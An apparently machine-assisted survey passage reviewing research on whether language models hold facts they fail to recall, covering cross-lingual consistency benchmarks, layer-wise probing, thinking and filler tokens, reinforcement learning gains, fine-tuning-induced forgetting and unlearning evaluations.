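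These results make it harder to use location to tell whether a model lacks a fact or can't retrieve it. If "was born in" and "is native to" rely on different neurons, a model that answers only the first may have failed to retrieve a fact that both wordings share, or it may lack the association that the second requires. Success with one wording therefore doesn't show that other wordings use the same stored information. Reverse questions raise the same difficulty.

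Replacing a hidden state can still show whether a model has stored a fact that it fails to retrieve, as it did for Jang and colleagues' invented capitals. For a real fact, a similar replacement would be better evidence of a recall failure than finding the neurons the model uses for one wording of the question. The inserted state would have to come from a request about a different subject, so that it could not supply the answer.

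## Asking in another language

A model can answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. For example, several models correctly answer Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from, but answer wrongly in English and Swahili. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) take such cases as a sign that models often store facts separately for each language. However, the weights could instead hold the fact once, in a form that the models can retrieve when asked in Arabic but not in English, which would make the English error a recall failure.

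### Measuring the gap

Aggarwal and colleagues gave 14 open models about 800 questions in each of 13 languages. The answer to every question was a country, and the researchers paired each language with one country, such as Swahili with Kenya. They then compared the error rate on questions about the language's paired country with the error rate on all other questions. The table shows four of the models.

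| Model | Errors, own country | Errors, other countries | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4% | 9.9% | 0.862 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 25.8% | 0.651 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0% | 45.8% | 0.473 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 41.9% | 69.9% | 0.563 |

The transfer score depends only on the difference between the two error rates:

transfer score = 2 × (1 / (1 + difference) − 1/2)

For Llama 3 70B, the difference is 0.0985 − 0.0236 = 0.0749, which gives a transfer score of 2 × (0.930 − 0.5) = 0.86. A model that is wrong equally often in both columns scores 1, even if it is wrong every time. Phi-3.5 makes more errors than Gemma 2 2B in both columns but gets a higher transfer score. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore combine the transfer score with a separate score for accuracy.

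Guessing could produce the same pattern. A model that answers "Nepal" when it is unsure about a question in Nepali will be right whenever the answer is Nepal, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Counting how often it wrongly answers "Nepal" to Nepali questions about other countries would show how much guessing contributes.

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced a measure that ignores accuracy altogether. *RankC* compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. For each number j, it takes the top j candidates in each language and calculates the share that the two lists have in common, P@j. It then averages these shares, giving most weight to the top of the list:

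RankC = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … , where each weight is about 2.7 times the next and all of them add up to 1

In one example, a model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks them Italian, English, Russian when asked in English, and Italian, Russian, English when asked in Spanish.

| Top j | Shared candidates | P@j | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | 1/1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
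| 2 | Italian | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | All three | 3/3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The total is 0.88, although the right answer is English and the model is wrong in both languages. The score for a pair of languages is the average over all questions.

Qi and colleagues applied RankC to about 6,800 queries in 17 languages, with about ten candidate answers each. Average consistency was 25% for BLOOM-3B and 32% for two other multilingual models, mT5 and XLM-RoBERTa. Two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 16%, and two languages that always agreed on the top answer would score at least 63%. From the smallest BLOOM model to one with 7.1 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 27.8%, but consistency rose only from 23.1% to 26.3%.

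Across 53 languages, the consistency of a model's answers between two languages correlated more strongly with how many tokens the languages share (about 0.7) than with how closely they are related (0.3 to 0.4). A model can give different answers even in closely related languages when the two versions of a question have few tokens in common. For example, when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3B correctly answered London in Russian but answered Moscow in Ukrainian.

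### Facts documented in only one language

Many of these facts appear in several languages, so a correct answer in Spanish may come from Spanish text. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by using Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only in the German edition. Human annotators checked the 384 questions and their translations into the other 11 languages.

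A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the test. *Overall success* is the share of all questions that earn credit. *Transfer* is the share that earn credit among questions the model answered correctly in the source language. Dividing overall success by transfer gives the model's accuracy in the source language.

| Model | Right in source language | Transfer | Overall success |
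|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

The transfer scores appear to include the source language, where the answer is right by definition. Without that language, Gemini's score would be about 62% and Olmo's about 10%.

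For Gemini 2.0 Pro, facts transferred best between languages with the same script. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, did as well as the European languages in the test, although it is unrelated to them. The lowest score, 23.5%, was for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese. Among Qwen2.5 models, transfer levelled off at about 14 billion parameters while overall success kept rising, so models above that size gained mainly by answering more questions in the source language.

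Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Telling it that it could use its knowledge in other languages hardly changed its transfer score (62.3% to 64.4%). Naming the source language raised the score to 70.0%, and adding the source article's title raised it to 75.8%. The title is a risky hint because it can be the answer, as it is for Tobias Meister. Naming the language is safer, although a model told to use German sources may guess from a shorter list of German names.

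When the prompt included the source paragraph in its original language, Gemini's overall success rate rose to 94.3%. Gemini could therefore nearly always read a fact in one language and state it in another, so most of its closed-book errors must have a cause other than translation.

In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two documents, one in English that lacked a fact and one in another language that contained it. Five larger models, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. They had the fact in front of them, so this gap was not a failure of recall. Some of small models' errors in closed-book tests may also have nothing to do with recall.

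Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, propose that these gaps arise simply because a model's answers vary more when the question is not in the source language. Methods that combine several responses raised cross-lingual transfer by up to 12 points. Combining responses adds no facts to the model, so it could already produce many of the recovered answers, though not reliably.

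### Recalling in one language and answering in another

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama 3.2 3B for the point where recall goes wrong, using 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Like Geva and colleagues, they read likely answers from the last token's hidden state at each layer. When the model answered correctly, the English answer ranked highest first, around layer 21, and the answer in the language of the question overtook it only in the last few layers. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls facts through largely English mechanisms and then translates the result.

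The model got 78.7% of the questions wrong. In 21.7% of these errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model did not convert it into the right final answer. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never ranked first. This group may include facts that the model can't recall in English either, or has never stored.

Lu and colleagues developed a repair for each type of error. Both add a fixed set of numbers to the last token's hidden state:

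- *Translation vector:* They subtracted the average state during factual questions from the average state during requests to translate a word. Adding the difference at layer 21 raised the share of correct English intermediates that became correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%.
- *Recall vector:* They averaged the states produced by prompts with five solved examples, doubled the result and added it at layer 3. The right English answer then appeared more often in the middle layers.

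Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19.0 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. They worked better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy overall.

Each vector is the same for every question and language, so it can't contain the answer to a particular question. This is good evidence that the model had stored many of the recovered facts. But some of the gain may come from answering in the right format. The prompt was an unfinished sentence, and a response counted as correct only if the answer came immediately after it. Solved examples show the model to give only the answer, and putting five in the prompt worked even better than the vectors. Several of the relations, such as religions and colours, also have few possible answers, which makes lucky guesses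 more likely.

When a model reaches the correct answer in English as an intermediate step but then answers wrongly in another language, it hasn't always failed to recall the fact. In some cases it may know the fact but not the word for the answer in that language. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to translate the answers directly, it got only 56.1% right.

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found a similar late switch in Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M. They tested each model in the languages it supports, using KLAR, their set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto".

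They also compared hidden states for the same question in two languages. Similarity peaked at about 0.8 (1 means the states point in the same direction) in the middle layers. Similarity was lower when the two questions asked for the capitals of different countries, so the shared states carried information about the answer as well as the type of question.

The shared stage can be in languages other than English. In Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, the middle layers mostly gave English words. In BLOOM, whose training text was 31% English, the middle layers gave words from several languages, mainly ones that use the Latin alphabet.

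To bypass the late switch, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers with a simple formula:

final state = W × earlier state + b

They fitted W and b separately for each language, using questions the model already answered correctly. The table compares this shortcut with using Google Translate to translate the questions into English and the answers back.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
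| No change | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Translation into English and back | 53.9% | 28.0% |

The shortcut removed about 15% of the errors in each model. That is too few to establish Wang and colleagues' claim that the late switch is the main point of failure, though a better shortcut might correct more. Their study also focused on questions the model answered correctly in English, which leaves out facts it can't recall in any language. This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found that most errors arose earlier.

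### Facts that are rare in a language

A model may also fail to answer a question in one language because it rarely saw the fact in that language during training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using OLMo 7B, whose training text is public. For 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The share of facts the model recalled rose with the logarithm of this count (a correlation of 0.93). The pattern held within individual languages and emerged early in training.

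Frequency is less informative about single facts. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cutoff that best separated recalled facts from the rest. These cutoffs classified 60% of facts correctly in Spanish and 84% in Greek. They compare such figures with random guessing, which is too easy a baseline. If the model failed on 80% of the Greek questions, always predicting failure would be right 80% of the time.

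The model also recalled many facts below the cutoff, including 209 in Arabic, 296 in Chinese and 330 in Russian. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. As evidence, they found that the rare facts the model recalled had hidden states closer to those of their English versions than the rare facts it got wrong did. However, many of the rare facts it recalled were about continents or religions, which have so few possible answers that the model could have guessed.

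The counts are also less reliable for languages that share a script. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a count of French documents also includes English ones. Liu and colleagues report that this does not change their main findings.

Frequency is a strong explanation for why a model does worse in some languages, but it doesn't show whether the weights lack the fact. In WikiProfile, large models had stored most rare facts but often failed to recall them. A fact that is common in English and rare in Catalan may likewise be in the weights but only weakly linked to the Catalan question. The OLMo results fit this account, since when the model recalled a fact in another language, it almost always recalled it in English too. The results would also fit if the model had learned the Catalan version separately but too weakly to use. Telling these explanations apart would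 require varying the documents in the two languages independently during training.

### Training for consistency

If models have stored the facts, training them to answer consistently should improve their answers about facts outside the training set. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, tested this with 58,807 facts in 12 languages. They trained OLMo 2 7B, which had learned mostly from English text, and Qwen2.5 7B, which had seen more languages, on multiple-choice questions. They compared four methods:

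- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on the right answer in each language separately.
- *DCO*, the method of *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026), brings the model's probabilities for matching answers in different languages closer together.
- *CM-Align* uses the model's English behaviour as the standard for other languages.
- *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards right answers and adds a bonus when the model is right in all 12 languages.

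The next table shows the changes in percentage points. The first four result columns cover open KLAR questions in seven languages used in training and ten new ones. The last column is the share of new PolyFact questions, with options shown, that Qwen answered correctly in all 12 languages.

| Training | OLMo, trained languages | OLMo, new languages | Qwen, trained languages | Qwen, new languages | Qwen, right in all 12 |
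|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 24.6% | 13.3% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 5.3% |
| Supervised | +1.3 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 | +3.4 |
| DCO | +6.3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +6.5 |
| CM-Align | +11.8 | +8.9 | +5.6 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| GRPO | +8.4 | +5.9 | +9.4 | +8.2 | +2.4 |

DCO made Qwen the most consistent at recognizing answers when the options were visible, but it barely improved open recall, which GRPO improved most. A benchmark with only multiple-choice questions would therefore have ranked the methods differently from one with open questions.

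Von Rad and colleagues conclude that inconsistency has more to do with unreliable access than with missing knowledge. The gains in languages left out of the training support this, because the training did not state the facts in those languages. But better access across languages cannot fully explain the gains, because GRPO also raised OLMo's accuracy in English, from 62.9% to nearly 74%. That gain of almost 11 points was larger than the gains in Japanese (8.7) and Chinese (5.4). The training may have improved recall in general or taught the model to give answers in the expected form.

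By contrast, when the researchers first trained the models on parallel translations, mostly of TED talks, accuracy on open questions in the trained languages fell by 7.5 points for OLMo and 8.8 for Qwen. OLMo's accuracy on PolyFact's multiple-choice questions hardly changed, which suggests that the extra training disrupted how the model generated answers without erasing the facts.

### One store or several

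If a model stores a fact once for all languages, changing it in one language should change it in the others. Qi and colleagues tested this in BLOOM-3B by using ROME, the editing method described earlier, to insert the false statement "Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft" in English. They then measured Microsoft's share of the combined probability of "Apple" and "Microsoft".

| Language | Before the edit | After the edit |
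|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 81% |
| Spanish | 7% | 88% |
| Vietnamese | 1% | 76% |
| Hungarian | 5% | 19% |
| Greek | 1% | 9% |

Spanish and Vietnamese have high RankC scores with English in this model, while Hungarian and Greek have low ones. Five other edits gave broadly the same pattern, though not always as clearly. After an edit that credited Intel's Sandy Bridge chip to Samsung, Samsung's share rose from 7% to 40% in Hungarian and 45% in Greek. The names were the same tokens in every language, so shared spelling does not explain the difference.

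These results suggest that languages partly share stored facts, but six edits is a small sample, and Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. Even if an edit doesn't carry over to Greek, the languages may still share the fact, because the model might retrieve it by a different path when asked in Greek.

Invented facts would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could teach a multilingual model that Agnes Tarrow designed the Pellworth Bridge, using only English sentences, and then ask about the bridge in Greek. If the model failed, they could replace the last token's hidden state, as Jang and colleagues did, with one from an English question about who designed another bridge. If the model then answered correctly, it must have retrieved the fact using the bridge's Greek name, and the original failure would have been one of access. Success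 with a first-token cue would be weaker evidence because the cue supplies part of the answer.

If the replacement failed, the researchers could teach the model the fact in Greek and count how many repetitions it needed. It should need about as many as for a completely new fact if it stores facts separately for each language, and fewer if the languages share a store. The shared-store prediction holds only if the model has already practised the bridge's name and the form of the question in Greek, since otherwise an unfamiliar name could explain slow learning.

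Names cause errors with real facts too. When asked in Hindi which country Dijon is in, Llama 3 70B mistook the name for "De Janeiro" and answered Brazil, although it answered correctly in English. A tester can check for this by asking an easy question about the same subject, or by repeating the question with the name in its original script. If the model answers correctly only when the name is in its original script, it has trouble recognising the name.

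The answer needs similar checks. Wang and colleagues score whole answers because the Chinese names for South America and Antarctica begin with the same character, so a test of only the first token could count either as correct. Testers should also ask the model to translate the right answer in isolation, and should record correct answers in the wrong language separately. A model that replies "Ottawa" in English to a question in Chinese has recalled the capital of Canada, even if the reply is of little use to someone who reads only Chinese.

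## Thinking and further training as ways to gain or lose access

Besides rewording or translating a question, researchers can keep it the same and let the model write before it answers, or train the model further on other material. If the model then starts answering correctly, though nobody has supplied the fact, its weights probably held the fact already. If it stops answering correctly after learning something else, its weights may still hold the fact.

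This reasoning holds only if other explanations can be ruled out. The model may have inferred the answer from related facts, or it may guess better because it has learned which answers are common. If a question counts as solved when any of many attempts is right, more varied attempts will also solve more questions. After further training, a model may score higher just because it has learned to answer in the expected form.

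### What thinking adds

Gekhman and Herzig tested three models that can switch thinking on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference between the modes comes from how the model uses them. The researchers took 1,000 hard questions with short answers from SimpleQA-Verified and another 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions that cover the same four relations as the *Inside-Out* study. They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode.

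They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of the n answers to a question are right, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to pick k answers from the n − c wrong ones) / (ways to pick k answers from all n)

With two right answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gain often grew with k, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, thinking nearly doubled the score. Gekhman and Herzig conclude that thinking lets the models reach answers that they could hardly reach without it.

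The widening gap alone does not establish this, because thinking can take the model in a different direction each time, so 100 answers may cover more guesses. But pass@1, the average share of right answers, also rose, and variety alone is unlikely to raise it. Calderon and colleagues also ruled out variety as the main reason that thinking helped on WikiProfile. Lucky guesses are a smaller concern for EntityQuestions, where each question has a great many possible answers.

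The models may also have used thinking to infer answers. If so, thinking should have helped most with questions that need several steps. Gekhman and Herzig found no sign that it did in SimpleQA-Verified, but the set has few such questions, so their estimate is imprecise.

### Meaningless filler and related facts

To find out what makes thinking useful, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. The table shows pass@1.

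| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Normal thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second, so the comparison is rough. Even so, filler seems to have produced most of the improvement in single answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. In Gekhman and Herzig's explanation, every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later tokens can draw on the results. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler helped more as it grew to 2,048 tokens, but less at 4,096 and beyond.

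Among the results on thinking, this is the best evidence that the facts were stored, because the filler contains no information that could help the model infer or guess an answer. The filler is also the same text every time, so it doesn't add variety. The model might still combine facts in its hidden states, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did to get from Dallas to Austin, but most of these questions ask for a single fact.

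Individual cases are less convincing. When asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, the model answered 2019 without thinking. It gave the correct year, 2018, both after normal thinking that contained no useful facts and after long filler. Because the answers differ by only one year, the correct one could easily be a better guess rather than a retrieved fact.

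Filler never matched real thinking across the full range of k, so the content of the thinking must matter too. Gekhman and Herzig propose that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to recall, an effect they call *factual priming*. To test this, they extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that repeated the question or identified an answer to it, right or wrong, and gave the model the rest. These lists helped more than filler of the same length, with thinking on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with a list of facts worked as well as keeping the full text.

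Some of the remaining facts mentioned the right answer in a different context, which could have served as a hint. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the lists helped less, but still considerably more than filler.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking switched off. It still answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

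This success combines recall with inference. The model had to recall Birendra's name from its weights, but the weights may hold only the fact that he succeeded Mahendra, the ninth king, without linking him to the number ten. The list then lets the model work out that he was the tenth.

### When a recalled fact is wrong

The model generates the priming facts itself, so some of them are false. Gekhman and Herzig used a model with web search to check every fact in the thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when all the recalled facts were correct, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

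Hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the accuracy of attempts with a false fact against the accuracy of attempts without one, and fitted a line. Equal accuracy would give a slope of 1, but the slope was 0.84 for one set and 0.86 for the other. However, some groups had as few as ten attempts, and random variation in small groups can also lower the slope. The researchers didn't insert false facts to see whether the answer changed, so a false fact may cause the wrong answer, or both may result from poor recall from the start of the attempt.

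Using the check to keep only the thinking whose recalled facts were all correct would raise the model's expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This selection depends on web search, so the higher scores no longer measure closed-book recall.

Models may also be able to learn to think in ways that help recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't by default think in the ways that best help them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this thinking.

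### Rewarding right answers

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning without any thinking. They told three chat models to give only a short answer. For each training question, the model sampled five answers, and a larger model gave each one a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training method compares each reward with the others in its group:

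advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of five answers is right, it gets an advantage of about 2 and the others get about −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This training can teach new facts by trial and error, because a lucky guess that earns a reward becomes more probable. Better scores on the training questions therefore don't show that the model had already stored those facts. So Yang and colleagues removed every test question they found that asked for the same fact as a training question. They kept questions that shared only a subject or only an answer with a training question.

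The table shows accuracy before and after training on questions from each set.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

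The relative gain averages about 27% over all 12 combinations, and about 36% without SimpleQA, where only OLMo improved. The method also worked on larger models. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6%.

Part of the gain probably comes from answers that are easier to grade. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The people accepted 56 of the first group and 64 of the second, an increase of eight, while the grading model accepted 45 and 59, an increase of 14. The grading model never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 right answers from before training and five from after. The samples are small, but they suggest that a good part of the measured improvement is in how the models word their answers.

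Learning which answers are common could explain another part of the gains, especially on PopQA, which builds its questions from templates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers raised Qwen's PopQA score to 22.1%, almost the same as its score after reinforcement learning. But on Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning changed the three models' scores by less than three points, although it used the same answers. Learning common answers is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the much larger gains from reinforcement learning on Natural Questions.

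Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on SimpleQA to rare rewards, since the models seldom produced a right answer to reinforce. But training on the other datasets, where rewards were more frequent, didn't consistently improve results on SimpleQA either. More likely, models of this size have not stored most of these facts. If so, SimpleQA is a rough control, and the failure there suggests that the training adds few right answers when models have little to recall. The control is imperfect because SimpleQA's answers are also harder to guess.

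### Answers that had never appeared

For each question that a model first got wrong by greedy decoding, Yang and colleagues counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples taken before training. They then checked whether the trained model got the question right. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Right answers in 128 earlier samples | Questions answered correctly after training |
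|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

Training mostly helped with answers that the models could already produce some of the time. In pass@k scores, the trained models did as well with one or two attempts as they had with 16 or 32 before training. With 256 attempts, the gap between the models before and after training was much smaller. Yang and colleagues conclude that training takes answers the model could already produce but was unlikely to give, and makes them its most likely ones. The smaller gap shows that the model could produce these answers before training, but not that it had stored them, because 256 attempts also give it many chances to guess.

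The first row is the hardest to interpret. The researchers take it as a sign that some of the facts were stored but deeply suppressed, though they caution that their count is not meant to prove that a fact is stored or absent. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 samples (0.99¹²⁸), so the model could already produce some of these answers before training. Others may be new guesses that happened to be right. The grading model may also have rejected right answers before training because of their wording.

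To help separate these possibilities, researchers could ask the trained model about events after its training text ended, using questions with similar kinds of answers. The model couldn't have stored those answers, so its score would give a baseline for how often it guesses correctly. Without that baseline, 6–13% is best read as an upper limit on the share of the original questions where training restored access to a stored fact.

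Yang and colleagues also trained models on only the questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 samples. These questions made up about 18% of the training data but produced 83% of the full improvement. The same amount of data produced 70% when the questions were of medium difficulty and 31% when they were easy. In the hardest group, correct answers were very rare at first but became steadily more common. Some of that increase may come from facts the models learned through lucky guesses. The improvement on other facts is better evidence that recall became easier. It resembles Jang and colleagues' finding that practising a form of request with some capitals helped a model recall others.

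### Facts that seem to disappear after fine-tuning

Further training can also leave a model unable to give answers it gave before. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions whose answers came with explanations. Its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions rose from 64.8% to 65.5%.

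Those tests cover different facts, so the researchers also asked for the same facts in both formats. Accuracy on open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. Even when the question listed no options, the first token of the right answer was still the model's top choice about as often as before.

Chen and colleagues then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3% of cases, the answer was in the wrong format or too long. For example, the model might begin with the right name and continue into an explanation like those in the medical data. The scoring rule required an exact match with an accepted answer, so these responses counted as wrong. When the researchers put four sample questions and answers in the prompt, the model got 90.0% of the 300 questions right.

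The samples show the model how to answer without giving it the answers, so most of these facts must have survived fine-tuning. Many of the errors also weren't recall failures, since a model that names the right person and then keeps writing has recalled the fact. An evaluation that requires exact matches may therefore show a loss of knowledge when only the style of the answers has changed.

To reduce the loss, the researchers kept the model's next-token probabilities on general Wikipedia text close to those of the original model during fine-tuning. TriviaQA accuracy then fell only to 51.6%, which avoided about a third of the loss. Ordinary training on the same text increased the loss, lowering accuracy to 32.9%. The text itself therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and the researchers had also removed passages containing test questions or answers.

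### Forgetting that can be reversed

Invented facts allow a stricter test of whether a model has forgotten something. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

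They then took the model at various stages, retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost the facts would have scored near zero, because the retraining didn't include the facts being tested. The model scored nearly 100% when taken after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% when taken at the end of that training. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. They argue that the model still had the knowledge but had lost its ability to apply it to the task.

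This seems to conflict with Zucchet and colleagues' suggestion that learning about new people overwrites older associations. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), including Zucchet, found that both processes can occur at once. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose details came from separate lists of possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came only from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned even though the model was not trained on those people again, and then slowly declined.

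The researchers split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to each old question into two parts:

change in scores = average change for all such questions + change specific to this fact

The average change pushed all the old questions towards answers on B's list. Subtracting it removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The average is the same for everyone in group A, so it cannot encode who comes from which city, and the facts must have been in the weights throughout the collapse. The slow decline comes from changes to individual facts and is closer to real erasure.

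Recovery began once the model had learned the new facts well enough that the shared shift no longer helped. The model normalises its hidden states, or rescales them to a fixed size, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one person from another. Once answering questions about the new people requires those distinctions, training shrinks the shift and the old answers return. In a simpler network without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

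Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on real text. They fine-tuned the model on new facts and tracked its recall of real facts that it could recall beforehand. When the new facts paired invented people with random companies, cities, countries and languages, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When the new facts named the makers of real products, recall fell and did not recover. The type of product helps predict its maker, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it.

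Removing the strongest single direction from the change fine-tuning made to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is weaker evidence than the subtraction in the smaller model, because undoing all of the fine-tuning would also restore the lost facts. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

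### Unlearning: removed or only suppressed

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact, such as a private detail, from a model. *Unlearning* methods train an already trained model to stop producing chosen facts while keeping its other knowledge. If the model then can't answer a question about one of those facts, the training may have removed the fact from the weights or only made it harder to recall.

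Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define full removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed that date, it should be impossible to tell from the weights whether the model originally learned 1948 or 1949.

Their test resembles that of Zheng and colleagues. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the others. The retraining doesn't supply the tested facts, so if those return, they were probably still in the weights. They score the result as

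recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B without greatly harming its other abilities. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% under every method. The questions had four options, so if the original model scored 70%, for example, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%, far below 88%.

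The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high with one method but fell below 35%, close to chance, with the other two. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts from the original training.

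The researchers also checked that the test detects facts known to be present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. A failure to recover facts would be less informative, because if a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some would not bring back the others.

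Retraining can also raise a model's scores on facts it never knew. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about fictional authors invented after the model's release. Its accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions that should have been unrelated to the training questions, so the questions must have contained patterns that helped it choose answers.

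The test therefore needs a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger made this comparison for their birthday dataset, and such a model reached at most 31.2% accuracy after retraining, not far above guessing. For historical events, they had no otherwise identical model that lacked the facts, so some of the recovery may come from patterns in the questions.

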